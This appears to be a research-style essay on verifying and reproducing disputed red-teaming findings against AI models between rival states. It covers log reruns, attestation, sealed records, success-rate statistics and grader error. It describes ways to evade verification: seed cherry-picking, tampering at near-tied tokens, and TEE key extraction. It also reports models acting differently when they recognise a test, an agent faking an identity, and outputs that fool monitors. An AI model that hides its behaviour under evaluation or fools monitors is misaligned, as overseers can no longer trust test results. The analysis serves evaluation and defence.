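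A signed receipt proves that B's service sent a particular text in reply to a particular input, but not that the named model wrote the text, because the service signs whatever B has programmed it to sign. The receipt also has to cover the input. Otherwise, A could ask the model to repeat a dangerous paragraph and then show only the signed output.

B has several reasons to refuse, some of them respectable. Receipts would take away its easiest denial, and they would be equally good evidence in a copyright or injury lawsuit as in a dispute between states. They would also harm users' privacy, because a customer whose chats were stolen could no longer credibly claim they were fake. B may also not want to reveal which version answered which customer, since companies often move traffic between versions.

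But receipts also protect the host. A host that signs its answers can respond to a faked screenshot, such as the fakes of Google's search summaries, by asking for the receipt. It loses this protection if it can withhold receipts at will, because a missing receipt then proves nothing. A reasonable compromise would be to issue receipts only to registered testers, for every answer they get. B would then know which accounts belong to testers and could handle their requests more carefully than other users', so A would still want to run some of its attempts from an ordinary account.

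### Rerunning the log on published weights

With an open-weight model, A doesn't need B's cooperation. A records a hash of the weight files, and anyone can download the same files from B and check that the hash matches. This shows which files A says it used, but A could have hashed the original and tested an altered copy. Somebody therefore has to run the original on A's inputs and check whether it produces the same outputs.

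Rerunning a prompt usually doesn't reproduce the output exactly, even when everyone is honest. Computers round the numbers they add, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. These small differences can change one token, and then everything after it can differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs with randomness switched off.

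Their method, Token-DiFR, avoids this by not regenerating the text. The verifier feeds the logged input and output through the model in a single pass. At each position the model gives every possible next token a score, ℓ, based on the logged text up to that point. The verifier then adds the random noise g that the logged seed produces, multiplied by the temperature T (the setting for how random the output should be):

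z = ℓ + T × g

The model should have chosen the token with the highest z. The gap is the difference between that token's z and the z of the token in the log, so it is zero when the two tokens match. Rounding errors can swap two tokens only when they are nearly tied, so a genuine log has few nonzero gaps, and nearly all of them are small. A sentence that a person typed or another model wrote should have large gaps throughout. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages over many tokens and compares the result with that of runs known to be genuine.

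In the experiments, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't there were typically only two or three candidates. Within 300 tokens, the method could tell almost perfectly when a model's weights had been compressed to 4 bits. Subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect. The rerun is cheap because a model processes a finished text three to five times faster than it generates one, and generating text costs a few dollars per million tokens. If A's 200 outputs average 500 tokens each, checking all of them should cost less than a dollar. The main expense is a machine big enough to run the model.

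Karvonen and colleagues designed their method for customers who suspect that a provider is serving them a cheaper model. They tested it on compressed copies, wrong seeds and simulated bugs, but not on forged accusations. The method should still work with A as the suspected provider. It should expose a copy of the model with its refusals removed, at least where the removal changed the outputs in question. It should also expose a shortened prompt, because every score depends on the whole input. If A deletes the paragraph in which it gave the model the dangerous content, the logged output no longer fits the prompt.

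Because A chooses the seeds, it could try 20,000 of them, keep the ten that gave a harmful answer and log them among 190 failures. Every output would pass the rerun, but the reported rate of 5 per cent would be false. To prevent this, B could supply the seeds, or both sides could derive them from a public random number drawn after A has committed to its list of requests.

Karvonen and colleagues also built a version that compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal state. It detects a 4-bit copy from just two tokens, but it is unsuitable for this purpose because, as they explain, methods of this kind show only that a text passed through the model, not that the model generated it. A claimant could type a recipe for a weapon, run it through the genuine weights, save the snapshots and get a perfect score.

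### When a mismatch means forgery

B's experts will find mismatches in almost any record, so they need a rule for how many to accept. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) reran honest outputs from four open-weight models. Between 0.4 and 1.75 per cent of tokens failed to match, so between 41 and 87 per cent of answers contained at least one mismatch. A host that treated a single mismatched token as proof of forgery would reject most honest records.

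They also tried the detector of Rinberg and colleagues, which labels each token safe, suspicious or dangerous, and raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. For every model, this produced false alarms on all or nearly all the honest streams within 250 answers, and it missed one of the two attacks entirely. The test is a little unfair to Rinberg and colleagues, who had left open how to combine the labels over time. The false-positive rate they report is also unclear, because their abstract puts it below 10⁻² (1 per cent) while their list of contributions puts it at 10⁻² per cent, a hundred times lower.

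Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replace the hair-trigger with a running score that starts at 1. They first measure how often honest answers contain a mismatch that is hard to blame on rounding, and take a cautious upper estimate of that rate, q. Each new answer then multiplies the score by

1 + λ(E − q)

where E is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the size of the bet. Say q is 5 per cent and λ is 10, the largest value the method allows for that rate. An answer with a bad mismatch multiplies the score by 10.5 and a clean one halves it. For an honest record, 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. For a dishonest one it climbs quickly. The alarm sounds at 200, and the chance that an honest record ever gets there, however long the checking goes on, is at most 1 per cent. In the full method several such scores run side by side,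 each with its own idea of a bad mismatch, and the average counts.

There were no false alarms in 1,000 resampled honest streams for each model. An attacker who did not know the seed triggered the alarm after a median of 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed and tampered only where two tokens were almost tied often escaped detection, and always did on one of the Qwen models. A claimant knows its own seeds, so it could use near-ties to turn an occasional refusal into an answer. This would slightly inflate the answer rate, but the claimant probably couldn't write a whole recipe that way.

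The 1 per cent holds only if the honest runs used the same model, the same software and the same kind of prompts as the disputed record. Red-team prompts are deliberately unusual, so the parties should measure mismatches in honest runs on prompts similar to A's, without the attack if necessary. They should also agree beforehand which software is acceptable. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues found that switching to another common software library produced differences as large as those from running part of the model at lower precision. They left it to the user to decide whether such differences are noise or a fault, a question A and B would answer differently after the event.

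Rinberg and colleagues note that a rerun also assumes that nobody has tampered with the log, that the machine doing the rerun is trustworthy, and, if only a sample is checked, that nobody can predict which entries will be picked. The published hash makes tampering with the log detectable, and the entries can be chosen after A has committed. Finding a machine that both states trust is harder when each suspects the other's.

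In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted machine. It lets whoever ran the model prove that the computation was done correctly, without the verifier having to repeat it. One recent system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a single 500-token answer would take about 15 days, and proving A's 200 attempts would take more than eight years.

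### Closed models: comparing outputs

Karvonen and colleagues say that their methods cannot check a provider whose weights are secret. An outsider can still test whether two services behave alike. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) set out the standard test for this. The tester sends the same prompts to a reference version and to the suspect service, collects several answers to each prompt from both, and compares how much answers differ between the two groups with how much they differ within each group. The measure that proved useful is a crude count of the positions at which two answers have the same token.

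With 25 prompts, about ten answers to each and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent, meaning it caught a typical altered model about three times in four. It caught every swap between unrelated models and about 75 per cent of swaps between closely related ones, such as two sizes of Llama 3.1. It was poor at detecting small drops in numerical precision. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and flagged 11. At that false-alarm rate, one or two of the 11 could have been flagged wrongly.

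*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies Gao and colleagues' test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It also uses a method that tries to recognise a model by its answers. In Gao and colleagues' test, one service's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers statistically distinct from those of the official models. A claimant who cannot buy access directly, such as a Chinese laboratory that reaches an American model through a reseller, may therefore honestly report findings about a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* also warns that passing the test does not prove a model is genuine, because the test compares only the answers it collected.

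These tests cannot authenticate a transcript. They compare two samples of text, and A's ten successes are too few and too unusual to serve as a sample. The tests have a minor role in a dispute, such as checking a reseller or whether a service has changed. Even then, a positive result needs care, because every identity test that Lu and colleagues tried wrongly flagged an honest service in at least one legitimate configuration.

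### Closed models: secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a secure processor that encrypts its memory so that, in principle, even the machine's owner cannot look in or interfere. It can also produce signed evidence tying an output to the program that produced it (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). This is called remote attestation.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it for safety tests in which the tester and the model's owner do not trust each other:

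1. The secure environment starts up and signs a statement of the software it is running, and both sides check the statement.
2. The owner sends in the encrypted weights, and the tester sends in the encrypted test.
3. The environment runs the test and releases one overall result.
4. It signs a statement that binds hashes of the model, the test program and the test data to that result, and publishes it in a public log.

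A and B would both know what ran, without A seeing B's weights or B seeing A's prompts. The same environment then answers users' questions and signs a statement linking each answer to the model, the question and the test result. This gives users a receipt that B might refuse to issue, and they don't have to take B's word for which model replied.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues' abstract puts the cost at 21.7 times that of the graphics chip, but this leaves out the cost of the secure environment. Their prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens put it at about 48 times. Compression also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.9 to 51.4 per cent. The environment can certify that the compressed copy came from the original, but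 B could still say that A had tested a worse model.

Newer hardware has removed most of that objection. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software and 30 to 40 per cent with poorly configured software. They work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, but each of their comparisons changed only the security setting. Their tests ran on up to eight graphics chips at once, whereas as recently as April *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had called the lack of support for more than one chip the central limitation. The largest models are still a problem, because Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes, eight of these chips hold about 1.5, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure links between machines.

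A host that wanted to prove which model it was running would not have to invent much, because part of the technology is already on sale. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a model in a secure environment and publishes which versions of the model, the software and the system prompt it has approved.

A may still have reason to doubt the proof. Asad and Grunseid assumed the technology was secure and measured only its overhead. In 2025, researchers demonstrated two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a small device placed between a computer's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the way current chips encrypt memory, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Fixing this requires new hardware, which the paper argues is unrealistic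 to wait for. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail can extract the keys that sign the statements, so an attacker could run an AI model with no protection while the signed statements still looked valid.

These attacks need physical access to the machine. That is some reassurance to a bank that rents computers from a cloud company, but a dispute between states is close to the worst case, because B's government can enter the buildings where B's model runs. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of governing models in use, including attestation, and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, since a second rater checked only seven of the 20, but this finding is hard to dispute. The signed statement would carry more weight if the machine stood somewhere that neither state controls.

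Every statement also relies on a key that the chip's manufacturer controls, and Amazon, Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. In a dispute with the United States, China would be asked to trust a key controlled by an American company. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that each party can pick the statement it trusts. They acknowledge that this weakens secrecy, because breaking any one of the systems is enough to leak both the model and the test.

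### Silent patches and frozen copies

All this assumes the tested model is still available to check, but B may have repaired the weakness overnight without telling anyone. Gao and colleagues point out that hosted services also change without notice when the provider retrains the model or updates its software, so B may not have meant any harm.

A can prepare for this with little effort. On the day of the test, it should also send the service a few hundred harmless prompts and log the answers under the same timestamp. Later it can send the prompts again and run Gao and colleagues' test on the two sets of answers. The test is likely to detect retraining. In their experiments, it detected light extra training on computer code more than half the time, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. It would miss a new filter in front of the model, because the filter would leave harmless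 answers unchanged. A difference between the two sets would therefore suggest that B changed the model, but finding none would not show that B had changed nothing.

The better remedy is to require B to keep an unaltered copy of each released version, including its weights, system prompt, filters and serving software, for a fixed period after withdrawing it. B would publish a timestamped hash of the package on the day of release, before it knows what anyone will find. Storage is cheap, since even Kimi K3 fits on a few disks. Keeping an old version running is expensive, so B should have to run it again only when someone lodges a dispute.

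The frozen copy has to be kept long enough for testers to work. If Moonshot had replaced its model when it heard from Mindgard, a copy kept for 30 days would have been deleted before the finding became public. Six months seems a more sensible minimum. B could fairly object that a frozen copy preserves a dangerous weakness, so access should be allowed only for repeating the disputed test.

A dishonest host could hash one package and serve another. Only receipts or attested hardware would rule that out, but A's harmless sample would give some warning, because answers from the frozen copy should resemble those A logged at the time.

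### Keeping a dangerous record

A better record is also more dangerous, because it contains working attacks and, if A is right, usable instructions for something harmful. If A publishes it, anyone can use it, and if A gives it only to B, a rival gets the same material. If A keeps it, B can fairly say that nobody else has seen the evidence. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 faces the same problem. According to VOA, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

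A sealed deposit avoids much of this. A encrypts the record and lodges it with a holder both states accept, perhaps the neutral laboratory that will rerun the test. A and B can each keep part of the key, so neither the holder nor one state alone can open the file. A publishes only the harmless part: the model version, the settings, the times, the grades and a hash.

A can use a hash tree, which lets it later reveal one attempt while keeping the other 199 secret. It hashes each of the 200 attempts separately, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one string is left. A publishes only that string. To show attempt 17, A reveals that attempt and eight other hashes, and anyone can use them to recompute the published string. A has to add a random string to every attempt before hashing it, because B could otherwise guess a short prompt, hash the guess and see whether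 it matches.

B's experts would then choose which entries to open, under supervision and after A has committed. They would ask for the ten successes, and they should also ask for some failures, since a claimant could change the success rate by tampering with either. If A falsified 20 of the 200 entries and B opened 20 at random, B would miss all the false ones about 11 per cent of the time. Opening 40 would cut that to about 1 per cent, but it would also show more of the attack to more people.

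The two sides also have to agree on when to unseal the record. For a hosted model, A can release most of it once B has fixed the weakness and other developers have had time to check their own models. For an open-weight model, some entries may have to stay sealed for as long as people use the old copies.

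## What it takes to say that a result has been reproduced

A sealed, timestamped record can show that B's model once gave the ten outputs A reported, but B can accept this and still say that nobody else gets the same result. Someone other than A then has to repeat the test, and the two sides need to agree beforehand how close the second result must come to the first. The result has been reproduced if the repeat meets that standard. Even honest laboratories testing the same model rarely get the same number, so without an agreed standard B can treat any difference as a refutation and A can dismiss it as noise.

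### Three friendly laboratories and a maths test

In October and November 2024 the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Their group of government testing bodies, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), published the results as a trial of how countries might test models together.

One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each answer is a number, so scoring takes no judgement. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The Singaporean team still measured 89.9 per cent accuracy and the American team 96.4. The teams then exchanged code, read the transcripts together and found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways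 and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write. The Singaporean team's corrected figure was 96.2 per cent.

Britain's figure was 94.8 per cent, with a margin of 0.6 either way, and the American figure had a margin of 0.5. The two ranges do not overlap even after the debugging. Margins like these usually cover only the random variation expected if the same team ran the same test again, but a different team usually changes more than that. A's margin of error around 5 per cent has the same limit.

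In a second test, SQuAD 2.0, the model answered questions about short passages, including some questions that had no answer. Each institute wrote its own instructions, partly to see how much they mattered. The American team let the model reason first, spent extra time improving its instructions and scored 82.7. Singapore scored 77.5 and Britain 73.3, both with basic instructions. The gap came largely from how hard each team tried to get a good score, and nobody had made a mistake. Effort matters a great deal in red-teaming too, because a tester who doesn't try hard will find less and can honestly report that, and B's testers have good reason not to try hard.

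The three institutes were allies that met weekly, used public questions and tested a model anyone could download. A and B would have secret prompts, grades that depend on opinion and little wish to share code.

### Why honest repeats differ

Chance can have a large effect on a single try. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later network exercise on AI agents, in which the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models 79 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. One model solved 45 of the puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so with 39. Two laboratories that each tried every puzzle once would have disagreed about many of them, even with identical tests. The uncertainty in the average score shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Five tries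 per puzzle may be enough when successes are common, but not when they come once in 20 attempts.

Rounding differences between machines can also change an individual answer, as happened in the reruns of logged outputs. Over hundreds of attempts these differences should mostly cancel out, but they will not if one laboratory runs a compressed copy of the model or uses a different hosting service. The network lists both as causes of different scores.

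Unstated settings are a bigger problem because nobody can say in advance which ones matter. When Seah and colleagues raised the temperature, the setting for randomness, from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on the hacking puzzles fell by about 39 per cent while the other's barely changed. Korea's institute varied the temperature of a different model on fraud and data-leak tasks and found no significant effect. Rewording the agents' instructions made no significant difference on the hacking puzzles either, though wording had mattered on SQuAD. So a claimant can't justify leaving a setting out of the record by saying it is usually harmless.

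Language is one of these settings, and rival states will often test in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports an exercise covering ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Japan's institute found that attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. Translation can also change the request itself. In Malay, a prompt about forging handwriting became one about copying it, which sounds much more innocent.

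The exercise also shows how loosely people use the phrase "joint testing", since a report can name many countries when only a few repeated the tests. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, and only Japan and Australia ran independent tests, each in one language. Most of the other institutes translated prompts and graded answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists Kenya's independence as "none documented" because it finds no record that Kenya could choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation.

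A broken test environment can make a model look safe. In one of the hacking puzzles, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, and four of ten attempts failed because of it. Another puzzle needed a file from the internet that the test machine could not reach, though Seah and colleagues could open it in an ordinary browser. Both models failed that puzzle all ten times. If B's repeat of an agent test finds nothing, somebody should check that the task was possible.

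Finally, a model may behave differently when it appears to recognise a test. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report as concluding that models now distinguish evaluation from real use and change their behaviour. A model that suspects a test can behave worse. One agent in Seah and colleagues' exercise invented a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while remarking that people should use such simulations responsibly. In English, Seah and colleagues noticed at least seven such cases across the two models they tested.

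Either state can dispute a result by arguing that the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. B can say that its model complied only because A's set-up was obviously fake, and A can say that B's model refused only because it recognised B's test. Using the same environment for both runs removes part of the problem, and reading the transcripts for remarks about simulation catches some of the remaining cases. Neither measure would catch a model that recognises the test without mentioning it.

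### What a failed repeat shows

Suppose B's experts try A's attack 40 times, get nothing and announce that the finding can't be reproduced. If the true rate is 5 per cent, each attempt fails with probability 0.95. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all 40 fail is

0.95^40 ≈ 0.13

So even if A's figure of 5 per cent were exactly right, B would have about a one in eight chance of forty failures in a row. Such a run is good evidence only against rates above about 7 per cent, which is higher than A claimed.

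To rule out a 5 per cent success rate with the usual 95 per cent confidence, B needs 59 failed attempts in a row. A model with that success rate would produce such a run less than one time in 20, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

But A's 5 per cent is an estimate. By Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, ten successes in 200 attempts are consistent with true rates from about 2.7 to 9.0 per cent. A could reasonably answer B's 59 failures by saying that the true rate may be 3 per cent, since a model with that rate gets through 59 attempts without a success about one time in six. To exclude the lower end of A's range (2.74 per cent before rounding), B needs about 108 attempts without a success. Roughly, n such attempts exclude rates above 3/n.

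B will often get a few successes instead of none. Suppose B makes 200 attempts, as A did. By the usual two-sided test (Fisher's exact test, at the 5 per cent level), three successes would not differ significantly from A's ten, but two would. B could therefore honestly report a rate of 1.5 per cent, less than a third of A's, without refuting A's result.

All these sums assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often untrue. A may have tried 20 requests ten times each and got all ten of its successes from one request that always works. If B picks four of the 20 requests at random and tries each ten times, its 40 attempts have an 80 per cent chance of missing the one that works, and more attempts on the same four requests would not lower that chance. A's own range is also too narrow, because one working request out of 20 is consistent with a true share of anywhere from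 about 1 to 24 per cent of requests.

B can easily solve this by using all of A's requests and trying each the same number of times. Differences in success rate between requests then make the total vary less. For example, if one of the 20 requests always works and the others never do, ten tries at each give exactly ten successes every time.

### How both sides can quote true figures

If the chance of success is 5 per cent per attempt, an attacker who keeps trying has an even chance of getting through within 14 attempts. After 90 attempts the chance of at least one success is

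1 − 0.95^90 ≈ 0.99

A and B can therefore both be right when A says that the attack works 99 per cent of the time and B says that its model resists it 95 per cent of the time.

Published research has the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues say attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it properly. They compare the usual mistake to judging a new medicine by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival, which a larger sample would not fix.

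Changing a model's randomness settings can raise the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once over repeated attempts, while leaving the success rate per answer about the same. In one experiment, researchers sent 100 harmful requests to two small Llama 2 models under 49 combinations of randomness settings, and collected 49 answers to each request under each combination. The success rate per answer stayed at about 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the settings became more random.

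Suppose 20 of the 100 requests always work and the other 80 never do. The rate per answer is 20 per cent, and 49 tries at each request will succeed on only 20 of them. If all 100 requests instead work one time in five, the rate per answer is the same, but 49 tries at each will succeed on practically all of them. More randomness moved the models from something like the first case towards the second. For the same reason, A's 99 per cent holds only if the 5 per cent is spread evenly over its requests. If one request in 20 always works and the other 19 never do, 90 tries at each will succeed on only one request in 20, and so will 9,000.

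A finding should therefore state both the success rate per attempt and the share of requests that succeed within a fixed number of tries, and B should report the same two figures in reply. The rate per attempt describes what a casual user would encounter. The figure for 90 tries is more realistic for an attacker with a few hours to spend, unless the service bans accounts that keep asking.

Readers can convert one figure into the other only if the record shows every attempt at every request. Chouldechova and colleagues say that such mistakes often can't be corrected afterwards without very detailed logs, and they ran new experiments because the existing logs were not enough.

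### Correcting for the grader

Two laboratories can also collect the same outputs and count different numbers of successes. In the ten-language exercise, the grader model disagreed with human graders on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. When Seah and colleagues tested agents, whose long chains of actions are harder to judge, the two grader models disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the language. One grader in the earlier exercise passed an answer that refused to reveal a secret password but then included it, "Delta012", while denying that it was the password.

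Japan's institute counted an automatic grader's errors by type. Its staff judged 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, while the grader flagged 41. The harm rate was therefore 20 per cent by the staff's count and 10 per cent by the grader's. For the second model, the staff found 30 unacceptable answers and the grader 11. The staff also judged every flagged answer unacceptable, but they could see the grader's verdicts while they worked and may have deferred to some of them. Vij and colleagues recommend hiding the verdicts in future.

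Human graders also disagree with one another. A French and an English grader read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French grader thought there was enough detail to act on. Another set of prompts, which tested whether a model would break copyright, included a request for the whole of *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute objected that T. S. Eliot's work has been out of copyright there since 2016, so the request was an ordinary one in Canada. Two rival states will have many more differences like these, and they need to agree on whose rules graders follow before they count any results.

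When the parties know how often a grader errs, they can correct for it. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

which rearranges to

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

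Suppose a grader with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity flags 16 of 200 outputs, or 8 per cent, in a repeat of A's test. The true rate is then about (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 3.5 per cent, and about ten of the 16 flags are false alarms.

When the true rate is low, the corrected rate depends heavily on the grader's exact specificity. If the specificity is 93 per cent, the same 16 flags imply a true rate of about 1.2 per cent, and if it is 97 per cent, they imply about 5.7 per cent. To know the specificity to within two points, someone has to check around 450 harmless outputs by hand. It is easier to have experts from both sides read all 16 flagged outputs and a random sample of the rest. They can then discard the ten false alarms without using a formula, and use the sample to estimate how much harm the grader missed.

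A grader that is equally accurate on two models can still rank them wrongly. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two models each give harmful answers half the time and the grader judges about 80 per cent of each model's outputs correctly. It wrongly marks more of one model's answers as harmful and misses more of the other's harmful answers, so the measured rates of harm are 60 and 46 per cent. A host that replies that the other state's models are worse needs to check both kinds of error separately on each model.

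Some outputs are hard for any grader to judge. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an experiment in which leading models gave dishonest answers that sounded harmful but did not help. These answers fooled every monitor that judged them by their text. A's ten successes could include some like these, and only someone who knows the subject would notice.

### What a claimant should disclose

Independent repeats are rare in AI safety research even when no government is involved. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. This was a pilot in which one person read every paper, and by Navaie's interval the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 27.8 per cent. Zero out of ten is weak evidence for the same reason as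 B's zero out of 40, but it is enough to show that the practice isn't common.

The proposal by Vishwarupe and colleagues is meant to change this. They want NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, to require authors who claim that a powerful model is safe enough, or below some level of danger, to list each such claim. For each one the authors would state which version they tested, which safeguards were running and what uncertainty remains, including the grader's errors, and give confidence intervals. Each claim would also fall into one of three tiers:

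| Tier | Who sees the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone, in enough detail to rerun the test | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, with a public summary | A strong conclusion with stated limits |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, never a claim that a model is above or below a danger threshold |

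The last row is the useful one in a dispute between states. Vishwarupe and colleagues do not require anyone to release a dangerous record, but an author who shows it to nobody has to make a weaker claim. Their rule is meant for developers who say a model is safe, and it would work just as well for a claimant who says one is dangerous. A's record contains a working attack, so it belongs in the controlled tier. If A refuses even a confidential review, it could still say it has concerns, but other governments would have no reason to restrict B's model on that basis.

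The panel of five to seven people that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose would judge whether the evidence is adequate, but nobody would have to run the test again. A result could therefore be labelled "Confidentially Reviewed" without anyone having reproduced it. The panel would consist of unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI safety institutes, and the proposed hosts include bodies in Britain, the United States, Japan, the EU and India, but none in China. Beijing would not accept this as a neutral review of an American accusation, though it may be fine for a conference.

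The institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), has turned its experience into guidance. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announces a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026) has a separate section on debugging an evaluation, the step that closed most of the gap on the maths test. Singapore and Korea have also continued to work as a pair, and for *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) they combined test scenarios, tools and scoring criteria that each had developed. These practices come from institutes that trust each other. The American institute helped to lead the 2024 trial, but it is not among the participants listed for the ten-language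 exercise or the agent exercise.

### Yellow rain

States have argued over an unreproduced laboratory result before. In the late 1970s refugees from Laos, many of them Hmong, said that a yellow substance had fallen from aircraft and made people ill. In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. The United States blamed the Soviet Union, which denied the accusation.

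The evidence at that point was a leaf and stem from Cambodia. Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, had found trichothecenes, poisons made by moulds, in it. He later reported them in other samples, and a laboratory at Rutgers University found them in a sample that ABC News had obtained. But the US Army's own laboratory tested dozens of samples and found none, and Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down found none either. A United Nations investigation reached no firm conclusion.

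In 1985 the biologists Thomas Seeley and Matthew Meselson and three colleagues argued in *Scientific American* that the yellow spots were the pollen-filled droppings of wild honeybees, which leave the nest in swarms to relieve themselves. Two years later Meselson, Julian Robinson and Jeanne Guillemin set out the case against the accusation in "Yellow Rain: The Story Collapses", published in *Foreign Policy*. Most scientists who have looked at the matter now doubt the accusation, but the United States has never withdrawn it.

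The negative results alone could not settle the dispute. Laboratories had mostly tested different samples, so a clean leaf from one village was weak evidence about a leaf from another. Supporters of the accusation could also argue that the toxins had broken down before the later tests. Nobody had agreed how many clean samples would count against the original finding, or how sensitive a test had to be for a negative result to matter. The bee droppings weakened the accusation more than the failed repeats did, because they explained what people had seen. They did not explain why Mirocha found toxins, which could have come from contamination, a laboratory error or natural mould.

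Claims about an AI model are much easier to retest than claims that depend on evidence that decays, because anyone with a preserved copy of the model can sample new outputs at any time. But the parties still have to agree on what counts as reproducing a result before they see the new outputs.

### Three levels of reproduction

The word "reproduced" covers repeats of very different strength. The Association for Computing Machinery gives research papers separate badges for materials that are available, reviewed or validated. A protocol for disputed findings could similarly name the level of each repeat. The numbers below are for A's 10 successes in 200 attempts.

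| Level | What the repeater does | Passing rule | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same record rerun | Checks A's logged outputs against the model and grades them again | Mismatches stay below the agreed limit, and new graders uphold at least eight of the ten successes | The model gave these outputs, and they are harmful in someone else's opinion |
| Same attack, fresh samples | Sends A's 20 requests ten times each with new random seeds | At least five successes in 200 | The attack works repeatedly, at a rate that matters |
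| Same weakness, different route | Writes 20 new requests of the same kind and tries each in plain wording and with an attack of its own | The attack gets through on at least five more requests than plain wording does, and never the reverse | The weakness is not confined to A's wording |

Rerunning the record depends on proof of which model was tested. It can't show how often the behaviour occurs, because A could have logged the run that best supported its claim. If A claims only that the model can do something, one confirmed output is enough.

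The rule of five for fresh samples limits two kinds of error. If the true rate is 5 per cent, the repeat will produce fewer than five successes less than 3 per cent of the time. If the true rate is only 1 per cent, it will produce five or more about 5 per cent of the time. Two successes or fewer should count against A, since a model with a 5 per cent rate would produce so few only about one time in 400. Three or four should be treated as inconclusive, and the laboratory should then run another 200 attempts and judge the total by a rule that the parties have also fixed in advance. Parties who care about a rate of 2 or 3 per cent will need more attempts from the start.

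A repeat by a different route can't aim to match A's 5 per cent, because different requests will succeed at a different rate. It has to show that the attack does better than plain requests. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same demand of new attacks, since plain requests often succeed if someone repeats them enough. Both versions must therefore get the same number of tries. If the attack and the plain wording were equally good, all five differences would favour the attack only one time in 32. Failure at this level proves little, because the new team may just be less skilled than A's. The scores from the teams testing Llama on SQuAD were nine points apart, even though all of the teams wanted the model to do well.

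The level of reproduction to ask for depends on what B has denied. If B calls the transcript a forgery, rerunning the record answers the charge without anyone having to attack the model again. If B disputes the rate, fresh samples are necessary. If B says it has already fixed the problem, the repeat should take a different route, because a patch that blocks A's 20 requests would pass a test using the same 20.

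## Agreeing how serious a failure is

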